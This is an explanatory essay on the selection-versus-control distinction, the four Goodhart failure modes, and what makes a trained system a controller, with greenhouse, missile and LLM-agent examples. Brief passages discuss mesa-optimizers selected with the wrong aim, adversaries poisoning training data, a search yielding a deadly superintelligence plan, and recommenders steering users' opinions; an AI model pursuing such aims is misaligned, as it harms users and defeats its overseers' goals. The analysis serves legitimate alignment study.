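# Whether selection processes such as gradient descent and evolution produce controllers

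## Selection, control and the four ways a proxy can fail

Optimization, broadly defined, is any process that reliably brings about outcomes that chance would rarely produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed measuring its strength by how small a set of outcomes the process hits, out of all the possible ones. Training a neural network, the evolution of the eye, and a missile chasing an aircraft all fit this definition. *Selection vs Control*, by the AI researcher Abram Demski (2019), argues that the definition groups together two very different kinds of process. A selection process tries out candidates and keeps those that score well, while a control process senses its surroundings and acts on them, with only one attempt.

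The difference between selection and control matters because people who optimize usually aim at a measurable proxy for what they want, and proxies can fail in several ways. This kind of failure is commonly called Goodhart's law. Some of these failures seem to require someone to act on the world, which a process that only compares candidates does not do. Yet gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, and natural selection both work by selection, and both have produced things that act.

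### One output, or one path

Simulated annealing is Demski's standard case of a selection process. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by simulated annealing*, took the idea from the slow cooling of solids. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities. There are about 2.4 quintillion orders in which to visit them, too many to check. The algorithm starts from any order, swaps two cities at random and measures the new trip. If the trip is shorter, the algorithm keeps the swap. If the trip is longer by an amount d, the algorithm keeps the swap with probability e^(−d/T), where T, the "temperature", is a number that falls during the run. The algorithm keeps a swap that adds 10 kilometres 37% of the time at a temperature of 10, but only about once in 22,000 tries at a temperature of 1. Accepting longer trips early in the run lets the search move on from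 mediocre trips that no single swap would improve. When the steps run out, the algorithm returns the trip it has reached.

The algorithm evaluates trips without sending a salesman on them. It can construct any candidate and get a score for it, and trying a bad trip does not make a good trip any longer. Only the final output matters, so a million terrible trips along the way use only computing time. In Demski's account, the crudest selection process is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others in a single pass, though most of the power of selection comes from repetition.

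A heat-seeking missile is the standard example of a controller. It has a sensor and steering fins, and it cannot fly several routes and then pick the best. Two bodies are on a collision course if the direction from one to the other stays fixed while the distance between them shrinks. Many homing missiles use this fact to steer. When the line of sight to the target starts to turn, the missile turns the same way, with a sideways acceleration of N × (closing speed) × (rate at which the line turns), where N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. The rule doesn't compare routes. Each reading produces one correction, which helps determine the next reading. A bad turn early in the flight leaves the missile in a worse position, with fewer places it can still reach.

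This makes a controller's success harder to measure. We can judge a selector by how far its choice beats a candidate drawn at random. To judge the missile, we have to say what would have happened if it had been steered differently, and there is no agreed baseline for that. Demski acknowledges that he has no formal definition of selection or control, only two clusters of features. Some processes, including natural selection, don't fit neatly into their cluster.

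### How gradient descent and natural selection select

In gradient descent, the candidates are settings of a network's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The score is the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are on training examples, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes training as the choice of weights that minimize it. To get the next candidate, the algorithm computes the gradient, which is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way: new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient). With a single weight w and a loss of (w − 3)², starting from w = 0, the slope is −6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 0.6 and the loss drops from 9 to 5.76. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes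 how real training repeats this step, each time on a new random batch of a few examples. Because the batches are random, the scores are noisy. Only one candidate exists at any moment, and each is a slight modification of the last, but Demski still counts this as selection because a local search still selects from options, just from a short list of them.

The candidates in natural selection are organisms that differ in heritable ways, and many exist at once. Each one's score is the number of surviving offspring it leaves, though nobody sets or calculates this score. Those offspring are the next candidates, and they resemble their parents apart from mutation and the reshuffling of genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes this as a cycle that needs variation, inheritance and reproduction, and that can explain adaptation once it repeats. Suppose half the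 wolves in a population have long legs, and they raise 12 pups for every 8 that the others raise. If leg length passes intact from parent to pup, 60% of the next generation has long legs, and the cycle starts again. Evolution is an awkward case of selection because it has no final output, and every candidate has to live and die in the real world. Demski classes it as a selection process, but concedes that in this respect it looks less like an algorithm in which only the end result counts and more like one in which every step counts as it happens.

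How far do the two procedures resemble each other underneath? Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both in one form:

Δθ = **M** f + b + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in the traits or weights, f is the slope of performance with respect to them, and **M** is a matrix that rescales the step. The term b covers extras such as momentum, and ξ is noise. For plain gradient descent, f is the slope at a single point and **M** is a constant. For natural selection, **M** is the covariance matrix of traits across the population, so a trait that does not vary cannot respond to selection, however useful a change in it would be. In the wolf example, if long legs are scored as 1 and short legs as 0, the variance of the trait is 0.25. Relative fitness is 1.2 for the long-legged wolves and 0.8 for the others, so the slope is 0.4. The product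 of the variance and the slope is 0.1, which matches the rise from 50% to 60%.

The similarity between gradient descent and evolution was noticed before Frank's version of it. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that an equation Russell Lande published in the 1970s describes evolution as an ascent along the gradient of the logarithm of mean fitness. The similarity is a good reason to discuss the two selectors together, but it can't be used to predict what they will produce, because Frank presents the law as a way of dividing up change and explicitly not as an empirical hypothesis. For example, an equation for how fast leg length spreads among wolves doesn't determine what a wolf does with its legs.

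### Proxy and goal

A selector needs a score, and the score is seldom exactly what its designer wants. What the designer wants is the goal. The quantity that the process measures and optimizes is the proxy. A school wants its pupils to learn and measures their test results; a developer wants a helpful model and measures loss on a set of examples. (Natural selection has no designer, so any talk of its goal is a figure of speech.)

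The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". Others have since extended the remark to nearly every way a target can go wrong. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguished four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) described them more formally. In the later paper's basic setting, a "regulator" (whoever is doing the optimizing) cannot act directly on the goal, V, and so keeps only those states of the system in which a proxy, U, reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold applies selection pressure, which is enough to produce two of the four failures.

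### Failures that come from choosing

Regressional Goodhart happens because selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. In the simplest model, the proxy U equals the true value V plus a random error X. A candidate with a very high U probably has both a high V and a lucky X, so V tends to be lower than U. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a candidate that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. Garrabrant gives the example of basketball, where height helps, but a random seven-footer in their twenties is probably a worse player than the best in the game, who by Garrabrant's reckoning was only 6 feet 3 inches. Garrabrant considers this the mildest of the four failures, since the top-scoring candidate is still the best bet, even if it turns out less good than its score suggests. It is also the one failure that can't be eliminated,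 because it affects every inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy reaches values so high that its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Height is a proxy for basketball ability, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The regulator's model may have been an approximation that was accurate enough only in the ordinary range, like a straight line fitted to a gentle curve. Or the relation itself may change at extreme values, as the usual relation between wind speed and height stops holding above a certain layer of the atmosphere.

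Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example that shows how this failure differs from mere noise. Suppose U and V are normally distributed and positively correlated, but only points inside some large circle are possible. If you sample a few points and keep the one with the highest U, its V will tend to be high too. As the number of samples grows without limit, the chosen point approaches the edge of the circle where U is at its maximum and V is zero, because the boundary now determines V instead of the correlation. Without the circle, this failure disappears but the regressional one remains.

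In both failures, the regulator only selects. Manheim and Garrabrant state directly that both require selection pressure and involve no intervention, which is an action that sets or changes a variable in the world.

### Failures that come from an action or another agent

Causal Goodhart occurs only when someone intervenes to raise a proxy that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. The intervention then does nothing for the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players tend to be tall, and take up basketball. Height is the goal and skill is the proxy. The two are correlated because height makes people better at the game, but practice improves skill without making anyone taller.

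An intervention can break the link between a proxy and its goal in several places. A teacher who alters the grades changes the proxy directly without changing what students have learned. A teacher who drills general test technique changes a shared cause of two test scores, and the scores then track each other less closely than before. The regulator can cause this kind of failure without being mistaken about anything. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, the builders of a wind farm may understand the local wind perfectly, but enough windmills will slow it, and the measurements that justified the site will no longer be accurate. Garrabrant's test for this failure is whether it goes away when one samples cases with a high proxy value instead of causing the value to be high. The case for the relative safety of selection rests on this point.

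Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goal, W. The agent learns that the regulator is rewarding U and arranges for high U to coincide with high W, whatever that does to V. If scouts pick players by height, aspiring professionals will lie about their height. Sometimes the regulator creates the motive, as in the possibly apocryphal story that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In other cases the agent had its own aims from the start and uses the regulator's metric to pursue them.

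Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which the other agent worsens the regressional or extremal error by applying selection pressure of its own, without tampering with any causes. This failure is therefore defined by a second agent responding to the proxy, whichever mechanism that agent uses. Garrabrant regards this failure as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

### What a selector puts into the world

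A training run that compares weight settings inside a data centre can still lead to causal and adversarial failures, because people train networks in order to use them. This is so even though the run sets no variable outside the machine and the candidates appear to be inert lists of numbers. Demski notes that effective controllers very often come out of a search, as when engineers train a network to drive a robot using gradients from a physics simulation. Evolution produced controllers much earlier. In *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller* (2018), Fabian, Sumner and colleagues reconstructed the hunting flights of two species of fly and found that they intercept prey using the same steering rule as guided missiles.

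Gradient descent now produces AI agents, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight". A selected system is what a selector outputs, such as a trained network or an evolved fly. The selector, the selected system and the way people use that system together form a pipeline. If the selector never acts on the world but the selected system does, does the pipeline still avoid the two failures that come from acting?

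## The argument that selection avoids causal and adversarial failure

An example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives one reason to think that selection avoids causal failure. An engineer scores several algorithms on some test inputs and keeps the best, hoping that it will also do well on inputs drawn at random. The engineer's choice doesn't affect how the algorithm performs, so Garrabrant counts this among the problems in which causal Goodhart cannot do any harm. Manheim and Garrabrant extend the point to someone who believes that a proxy causes the goal when a third factor causes both. If that person only selects, the mistake can make regressional or extremal failure worse, but it doesn't produce causal failure.

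Training a network resembles the engineer's choice, with far more candidates. Stretched to cover it, the argument runs like this:

1. Causal failure needs an intervention, and adversarial failure needs an agent that responds to the proxy.
2. A selector samples candidates without changing the world.
3. Gradient descent and evolution are selectors.
4. Pipelines built on gradient descent or evolution therefore face only regressional and extremal failure.

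Neither work makes a claim as strong as line 4. In 2017 Garrabrant couldn't think of a good example of causal Goodhart in AI, and observed that most AI did not act in environments where it would matter. Line 4 is roughly true for a network that labels photographs, but causal Goodhart matters much more for an agent that sends emails and runs code.

### From the selector to the pipeline

Lines 2 and 3 are about a selector, and line 4 is about a pipeline. Suppose a company wants a network to run its greenhouses. It has ten years of logs, in which the plants grew well on days with high thermometer readings. Growth is the goal and the reading is the proxy. Training compares weight settings by how well they predict, from the logs, which heater settings come before high readings, and it doesn't operate any heaters.

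Then the company connects the network to the heaters and uses it to get high readings. Turning up the heater right beside the thermometer raises the reading fastest, but the plants at the far end stay cold. This is causal failure, even though all of the argument's claims about the training run are still true.

Adversarial failure can occur in the same way. For example, an employer might train a network on old job applications to pick out promising candidates. Next year's applicants can tailor their applications to the network, which earlier applicants couldn't do because it didn't exist yet.

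The table takes each line of the argument and applies it to the selector, to the selected system and to the pipeline.

| Line of the argument | Selector | Selected system | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Causal failure needs an intervention; adversarial failure needs a responding agent | True, and a run on stored data usually contains neither | True, and the system may intervene or be the agent | True, and putting the system to use can bring in both |
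| 2. It samples without changing the world | True if the trials stay inside the computer | False once it acts | False if any part of it acts |
| 3. It is a selector | Widely accepted for gradient descent, disputed for evolution | Does not follow: what a selector outputs need not select anything | False: it contains a selector along with other things |
| 4. It faces only regressional and extremal failure | Follows, if nobody who can affect the candidates responds to the score | Does not follow | Does not follow |

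In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim had already located the danger of causal failure outside training. Manheim argued that it becomes possible as soon as people let a system pursue a goal by interacting freely with the wider world, without restricting its methods. For example, people might campaign against a bird that eats crops, forgetting that it also eats other pests. Manheim expected such failures to appear in deployment rather than in limited tests beforehand, because test worlds are simple and well specified, and people usually choose the system's available actions with the relevant causes in mind.

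The 2018 essay exempted only oracles, systems that answer questions and do nothing else. A year later Manheim was less sure of this exemption, because people who rely on a powerful oracle are also part of the pipeline and may make irreversible changes on its advice.

### Manheim and Demski in 2019

Manheim returned to the question in a four-part series starting in July 2019, shortly after Demski had distinguished selection from control. Manheim recalled that this difference had caused difficulty in developing the taxonomy. The series follows a rocket from design to flight.

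Engineers begin with simplified equations they can solve outright. Manheim calls this direct solution and treats it as a separate category because it requires no search. Next they search among simulated designs and flight paths. Then they build and test rockets, often to destruction, and use the results to correct the simulation. Up to this point the work is mostly selection.

The flight itself is pure control. A guidance system fires the engines to keep the rocket near its planned path, using simplified physics because it has to compute each correction in time. Its designers may let it make small revisions, such as planning with 98% of the expected thrust if that is what the engines deliver, but they probably won't let it change the plan from one orbit to two.

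In Manheim's account, different failures dominate at different stages. A search for fuel-efficient paths may return a slingshot around the sun that would kill the crew, and a search for efficient shapes may return a rocket that nobody can fit inside. Manheim considers such failures in choosing a path or design especially damaging for selection and perhaps less worrying for control. Once the rocket is in flight, causal failure is the more serious threat. A controller can't sample a state of the world without entering it. If doing so changes the world, the controller can't reset it and keeps steering by a model that no longer fits.

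Causal failure also needs less optimization than one might expect. Manheim's example is someone filling a cup with water. If they pour too much, the water spills, which is an extremal failure. If they push the cup against a wall to catch more of the water, the cup may break, which is a causal failure and can happen when the cup is only half full.

The last part of the series covers mesa-optimizers, which are selected systems that themselves optimize something. Manheim describes them as control systems built within selection systems, and distinguishes two ways they can go wrong. The selection process may produce a system with the wrong aim, or the system may fail at the aim it has. The rocket's guidance is a mild example of a control system built this way. It inherits parameters from the design process and cannot check whether they still make sense, so a change in conditions can badly impair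 it.

On this account, line 4 is false for any pipeline that produces a controller. The rocket analysis neither supports nor undermines line 4's claim about adversarial failure, because Manheim left out adversaries to keep the setting simple.

In reply, Demski first suggested that Goodhart's law should perhaps apply only to selection, though the causal kind might be an exception. A selection process has an explicit score, which we can compare with what its designer wanted. A controller may have no score, in which case we infer its goal from the outcome it steers towards and have no separate proxy to compare with that goal. If a controller did contain an explicit objective, Demski thought this would probably be because it was running its own search, and Goodhart's law would apply to that search.

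In the same comment, Demski made the exception more precise, writing that causal failure applies to selection only when someone is using the selection to implement a controller. The failure is then a kind of error in the controller's model of the world. Demski called all of this "vague and fuzzy and only weakly endorsed". A later comment withdrew the claim that the four categories should not apply to controllers, and said instead that applying them to controllers is more complicated.

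The retraction seems right. The greenhouse network may have no score inside it, but the company still measures temperature and wants healthy plants, and the temperature can be on target while the plants are unhealthy, whatever the network's internals look like.

The remark about selection inside a controller is the more useful part of the exchange. Suppose the greenhouse network planned by simulating a thousand heating schedules, predicting the thermometer reading for each and carrying out the best one. The 999 rejected schedules have no effect on anything, so the comparison is as clean as the engineer's comparison of algorithms. The plants still go cold, because the candidates were actions, and carrying out the chosen one is an intervention. Avoiding this failure therefore depends on what the candidates are and what happens to the winner, as well as on the comparison having no effect on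 the world.

### Trials that change the world

Manheim defines a selection system as one that samples only in ways that don't affect the larger system, which would make line 2 true by definition. But the same series includes a case that is hard to fit to this definition. Engineers who test many rockets mean only to sample designs, but the tests leave debris in space that makes collisions more likely in later tests.

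If every design were equally exposed to the debris, the ranking might survive. But suppose a light design outscores a heavily shielded one in tests while the orbit is still clean. Fifty launches later, the shielded one would be the right choice, but the early scores still favour the light one. This resembles the wind farm whose windmills slow the wind, which Manheim and Garrabrant count as causal failure. It doesn't fit Garrabrant's narrower description, in which someone acts in order to raise the proxy, because the test launches aren't meant to raise a score. It is also a problem for Demski's "only", because the damage comes from the testing and not from any planner inside a controller.

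A trial can cost money without affecting later trials. *Selection vs Control* discusses the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to decide which lever to pull next. Demski regards it as a control problem because every pull costs something. Yet no pull alters the machines or affects what the next one pays. The gambler may lose a lot of money finding the best machine, but the losses don't make the payout estimates wrong. Line 2 therefore requires that a trial leave later trials and the goal itself unchanged, regardless of what the trial costs.

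Gradient descent on a fixed set of examples meets that condition about as well as anything does. A bad weight setting wastes some electricity but doesn't change the examples. The condition may fail when gradient descent runs on live data. Manheim's example is a fleet of self-driving cars that share one network. The company updates the network with data from the cars, then puts the updated network back into them. If the cars change the traffic, the next round of training uses data that the last round helped create. Trained predictors can shift their own future data in a similar way without steering anything.

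### Adversaries need no intervention

The argument is weaker for adversarial failure than for causal failure, because a regulator that only selects is still exposed to adversaries. For example, scouts who do nothing but choose players by height can still be fooled by players who lie about their height.

Manheim and Garrabrant also give a model in which neither side intervenes. The regulator's score is the goal plus an error, X. An agent who knows this filters the candidates first, keeping those for which X multiplied by the agent's own payoff is high. Suppose X and the payoff are each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The agent keeps the candidates where both are +1 and those where both are −1, so the average payoff is still zero. The regulator then keeps the high scorers, which tend to have X = +1. Every remaining candidate with X = +1 also has a payoff of +1, so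 the regulator's own selection raises the agent's average payoff.

A training run is safe from this only if no such agent can influence its candidates or its examples. Anyone who can plant material in the training data, and who knows roughly how developers will use it, is in the agent's position. The danger may also come from one of the candidates. Garrabrant imagines a complicated search for a plan to reach Mars, which returns a plan to build a superintelligence that gets you to Mars but also kills you. The output of such a search is dangerous even if the search runs entirely on paper.

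### Is evolution a selector?

Demski wrote that natural selection is "obviously" a selection process, and several readers disagreed. One commenter on *Selection vs Control* checked it against four features from Demski's own list and found only one, direct feedback on each candidate. The commenter argued that natural selection can't try arbitrary candidates, because it is limited to slight changes to existing organisms. A candidate's quality also depends on earlier choices, since earlier organisms make up much of the environment, and the present population matters as well as the final output. The commenter allowed that Demski had already dealt with the point about small changes by counting local search as selection.

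Another commenter added that evolution works directly on the world with no model of it and can't go back, but granted that, unlike a missile, it tests enormous numbers of organisms in parallel.

Dependence on earlier choices is the failure that matters for this argument. When long-legged wolves spread, they catch the slower deer and leave faster ones to breed, so the next generation of wolves has to hunt faster deer. Each round of selection changes the test for the next, so line 2 is false of evolution even if line 3 is true.

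The idea that evolution is a kind of controller is as old as the theory of natural selection. Wallace's 1858 essay, *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type*, compared natural selection to the centrifugal governor of a steam engine, which "checks and corrects any irregularities almost before they become evident". As the engine speeds up, the governor's weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. Wallace argued that natural selection works in the same way by removing animals with an unbalanced weakness. *Optimal evolutionary control for artificial selection on molecular phenotypes* (2019) credits Wallace with the first account of natural selection as feedback control.

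The comparison of selection to a governor, which returns an engine to a set speed, fits only part of what Wallace described. Feedback control describes fairly well how selection keeps a well-adapted population as it is. But the main claim of Wallace's essay is that varieties move further and further from the original type, with no set point to return to, so feedback control is a poor description of changes such as legs becoming wings.

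A later remark on the dispute treats search and control as layers, with evolution searching through repeated control and humans controlling through repeated search. Over a few months, a virus that mutates in response to every attempt to wipe it out behaves like something that steers around obstacles. Over millions of years, it's easier to treat organisms as the results of a search. The remark fits both timescales, but it doesn't give a plain yes or no on line 3.

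The answer matters less than it might seem for natural selection, because Goodhart's law applies only when someone has a goal, and natural selection has no designer. Breeders do have goals, and *Optimal evolutionary control* treats their work as feedback control in the full sense. The breeder monitors a population that evolves partly at random and adjusts which animals reproduce in each generation. Researchers could steer the evolution of antibodies in the same way, by varying the contents and timing of the doses in a course of immunizations. In both cases a controller intervenes in the selector at every step, so the whole pipeline is open to causal failure from the start.

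Some people doubt that gradient descent is a form of selection. *Optimisation selective versus predictive* lists a network trained by gradient descent on Atari games as a product of selection, and a reader objected that there is no pool of candidates, no rejection and no competition. Biologists have a similar worry. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) asks what it can mean to select from a set of one, and notes that even advocates of a broad view of evolution have said that natural selection intrinsically involves populations. For gradient descent, the usual answer is based on Demski's point about local search and treats the possible next steps as the candidates.

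Garrabrant had doubts about the word "sample" too. In *How does Gradient Descent Interact with Goodhart?*, a question that Manheim's series partly set out to answer, Garrabrant pictured optimization as drawing many points and keeping the highest-scoring one, but was unsure how gradient descent fits that picture. Manheim thinks gradient descent is a little closer to control than random sampling is, because it moves through the space of weights step by step, but that it is still selection in almost all applications.

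Even if we called gradient descent a controller, it would control a model's weights, not the temperature of a greenhouse. The causal half of the argument requires trials that don't disturb the world, and whether a process has such trials doesn't depend on whether we call it selection or control.

### What survives

Demski suggests a resolution to the naming dispute: selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. A chess program is a controller if we ask how well it does in a game against a person, where every move counts and it cannot take one back. It is a selector if we ask how it compares thousands of positions before each move. Similarly, we can view a training algorithm as a selector by looking at how it tries out weights, or as a controller by asking how the one network it produces performs in the world, which is what researchers do when they measure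 generalization error. One of the researchers behind the term "mesa-optimizer" agreed with this reading in the comments.

If that is right, line 3 means only that we usually analyse gradient descent and evolution as selection. Such an analysis covers the candidates and their scores, but not what the selected candidate does afterwards. It therefore leaves out causal failure, so the absence of causal failure from line 4 is no evidence that the pipeline avoids it.

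A narrower version of the argument holds up whichever analysis we choose, since the choice doesn't change facts such as whether a test launch leaves debris. If the trials change nothing outside the comparison, and nobody who can influence the candidates or the data responds to the score, then comparing the candidates adds only regressional and extremal error. Training in a simulator or on a fixed, well-guarded dataset comes close to meeting both conditions, but training on live users often doesn't.

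The claim helps find the source of a fault. When the greenhouse plants go cold, the company would do better to move the thermometer. Training longer on the same logs would help little, because the fault lies in the thermometer's position, not in the comparison.

Even where both conditions hold, the comparison can pick something useless. A reply to Garrabrant's question retells the story of Soviet factories that made huge numbers of tiny, worthless nails because planners judged the factories by how many nails they made. A search that only compared production plans on paper by that measure would choose the tiny nails too.

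## What makes a selected system a controller

A pipeline becomes vulnerable to causal failure when its selector produces a controller and someone uses it. How often gradient descent and evolution produce controllers depends on what counts as a controller. There are four available definitions. All four give the same answer for a bottle cap, but a thermostat is a controller under some and not under others.

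### Situation and parts

Demski defines a controller as a system with one path on which every act counts, regardless of what goes on inside the system. *Selection vs Control* applies this definition to a series of cases. A bottle cap keeps water in very reliably but has no sensors or actuators. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but a device with many sensors and heaters could keep a room steady without storing the target in any one place. Demski thinks of plants this way, as very complicated thermostats with no visible target. A guided missile may also keep a simple model of where its target is. The last case is the chess program, a controller that searches.

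Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before the chess program, but doesn't say where. This definition is too broad, because it loosely fits almost anything that someone puts to use. Even a network that labels photographs fits, since it gets only one try at each photo.

Control engineers look for three parts, which a University of Illinois course describes as sensors that measure the quantity of interest, actuators that act on the system, and a control law that turns the sensors' signals into signals for the actuators. A flush toilet has all three. Its float follows the water level and closes the valve as the tank fills.

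Peet's *Lecture 1*, from a course on control systems, distinguishes two types of controller. An open-loop controller acts without measuring, like a timer that runs a boiler for an hour every morning whatever the temperature. A closed-loop controller has sensors, so the effects of its actions influence what it does next. Teaching material from Caltech describes this loop of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept in control. Engineers would call the boiler timer a controller, but it lacks the feedback that the closed-loop definition requires.

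### Small targets from many starting points

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) treats the thing that steers and the thing it steers as a single "optimizing system". This system tends to move from any of a large set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

A team of builders and their building site form such a system, because if someone pulls down a wall, the builders put it back up. A tree clearly qualifies too, since it can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down. Billiard balls don't qualify, because a nudge to one of them changes where they all come to rest. Nor does a bottle with its cap on, because a drop of water that gets out has no tendency to go back in.

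The definition also covers things that few people would call controllers, such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, which is a weak optimizing system, and a computer running gradient descent. Flint's example is a short program that finds the square root of two by taking small steps down the slope of (x² − 2)², starting from x = 1. If someone changes x to 5 while the program is running, it still ends up at about 1.414. Flint's definition therefore applies to selectors as well as to the controllers they may produce.

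A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that it leaves out learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent must be able to steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, pandemics and runaway global warming count as optimization too.

Flint also thinks that there is often no answer to which part of a system does the optimizing, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. That may be right about trees, but a company that has trained a network wants to know whether the network does the optimizing, because the network is the part it can change.

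### Adapting when actions have new effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if those actions influenced the world differently. This definition can also serve as a test for controllers. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

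Their worked example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. Three times out of four it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times out of four, the two percentages swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice goes left.

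The formal test also covers the case where an experimenter makes the mouse's choice have no effect on where it ends up. The mouse should then stop adapting its choice to the location of the cheese. If it kept adapting, it would not be doing so to reach the cheese.

The mouse can only adapt if it finds out about the ice, for instance by slipping on it many times. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that come before a policy is settled, which the policy can take into account, from changes that come afterwards. Suppose someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler. An existing thermostat turns the cooler on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent.

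The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy generally won't adapt because its weights are frozen. So in the usual case, training does the adapting, and the trained network isn't an agent by itself. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. A reader of the online summary of *Discovering Agents* replied that most people think of agents as physical things and will find it odd to count a system together with the history of its creation as an agent.

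Including a system's training history can change a safety analysis. Everitt and colleagues proposed training a recommender system on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of on real clicks. The recommender would then have no incentive to shift the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that such a user model often comes from past click data. If people started to react differently to recommendations, that data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and therefore the policy that training produces. On this reading, the system influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way, even if its weights never change after release.

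A language model's behaviour can change while its weights stay frozen, because it also depends on the context, the text the model has to work with. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) treats weights and context as two routes by which experience can change an agent's behaviour. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), companies run most such agents with frozen weights, so these agents can adapt only through their input. The system in that paper stores new skills in a memory outside the model, and its policy changes as the memory grows.

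In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a follow-up to *Discovering Agents*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and note that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. But in tests for *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), open-weight models had trouble using new patterns from their context, even when their internal representations encoded them. Frontier reasoning models had limited success working out how an unfamiliar environment behaved.

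### Eight cases

Some of the verdicts in the table come from Demski, who discussed the first five cases; Flint, who discussed bottle caps, trees and a network that recognises faces; and Kenton and colleagues, who discussed thermostats and frozen policies. The other verdicts apply the definitions to new cases, and a few are debatable.

| Case | One path, every act counts | Sensor, actuator and feedback | Small target from many starts | Would adapt to new effects |
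|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No, though its designers would |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes, together with the heater and room | No, though its designers would |
| Plant | Yes | Yes, for example when it grows towards light | Yes | Little by itself; its species may, over generations |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | Yes, together with a target in range | No, though its designers would |
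| Chess program | Yes | Yes, since it sees each reply | Yes, against weaker players | Only if someone updates its rules |
| Frozen image classifier | Barely, since no label affects the next photo | No | No | No, though retraining would |
| Language model answering one question | Yes, but the path is one answer long | No | No | If the question describes the change |
| The same model with tools and memory, in a loop | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can recover from setbacks | Yes, if it can detect the change |

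The missile is the clearest example of how the definitions differ. It senses, steers and hits a small target from many launch positions, so it easily meets the first three definitions, which concern what it actually does. It fails the fourth, which concerns what it would do if its fins had the opposite effect. If a mechanic connected the fins the wrong way round, the missile would turn away from the target and keep turning, because nothing inside it can correct the mistake.

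The chess program is a harder case for the fourth definition. Suppose the rules change so that bishops move like rooks. If the program keeps its rules separate from its search, a programmer can update the rules, and the search will find good moves in the new game without retraining. If nobody updates them, the program will keep planning moves for the old game.

### The same weights, once and in a loop

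The last two cases in the table have identical weights. If we write π for the mapping that the weights define, c for the context and a for the output, a model that answers one question computes a = π(c) and stops. In a loop, it repeats two steps:

aₜ = π(cₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ₊₁

The plus signs mean appending the new text to the old, and oₜ₊₁ is what the tools return after the action. This result depends on what the action did to the world, so the model's earlier outputs affect its later inputs. The weights stay the same throughout. The tools act as sensors and actuators, and the memory stores the results for later steps.

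Suppose a greenhouse is at 14 degrees, the gardener wants 20, and the model estimates that each unit of heating adds one degree. If the gardener asks it once, it recommends 6 units. But a window is open, so each unit adds only half a degree and the greenhouse reaches only 17. If the model runs in a loop, it then reads 17 and adds 3 units, which raises the temperature to 18.5, then adds 1.5 more to reach 19.25. Each correction halves the remaining error, even though the model's estimate is still wrong and it may never detect the open window.

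Within a single answer, a language model does have a kind of feedback loop. It writes one piece of a word at a time and reads what it has written so far, so it can sometimes catch its own arithmetic mistakes. But the loop includes only the text, so rereading the answer won't reveal that the greenhouse temperature stopped at 17.

The fourth definition separates the two cases less sharply. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people adapt when they learn that their actions have new consequences, and an easy way to inform people is to tell them in plain language. A language model can be told in the same way. If the question mentions that the heater now cools, the model can advise leaving it off. If the model runs in a loop, it could also discover the change by turning the heater on and seeing the temperature fall.

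The model and the thermostat both respond to their readings, but the thermostat keeps cooling a cold room, while the model may stop. One could object that the model hasn't adapted, since its weights still define a single fixed mapping from text to actions. We can describe its change in behavior as a new policy or as the same policy responding to more text. Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't force us to choose, because they accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables we include in the description.

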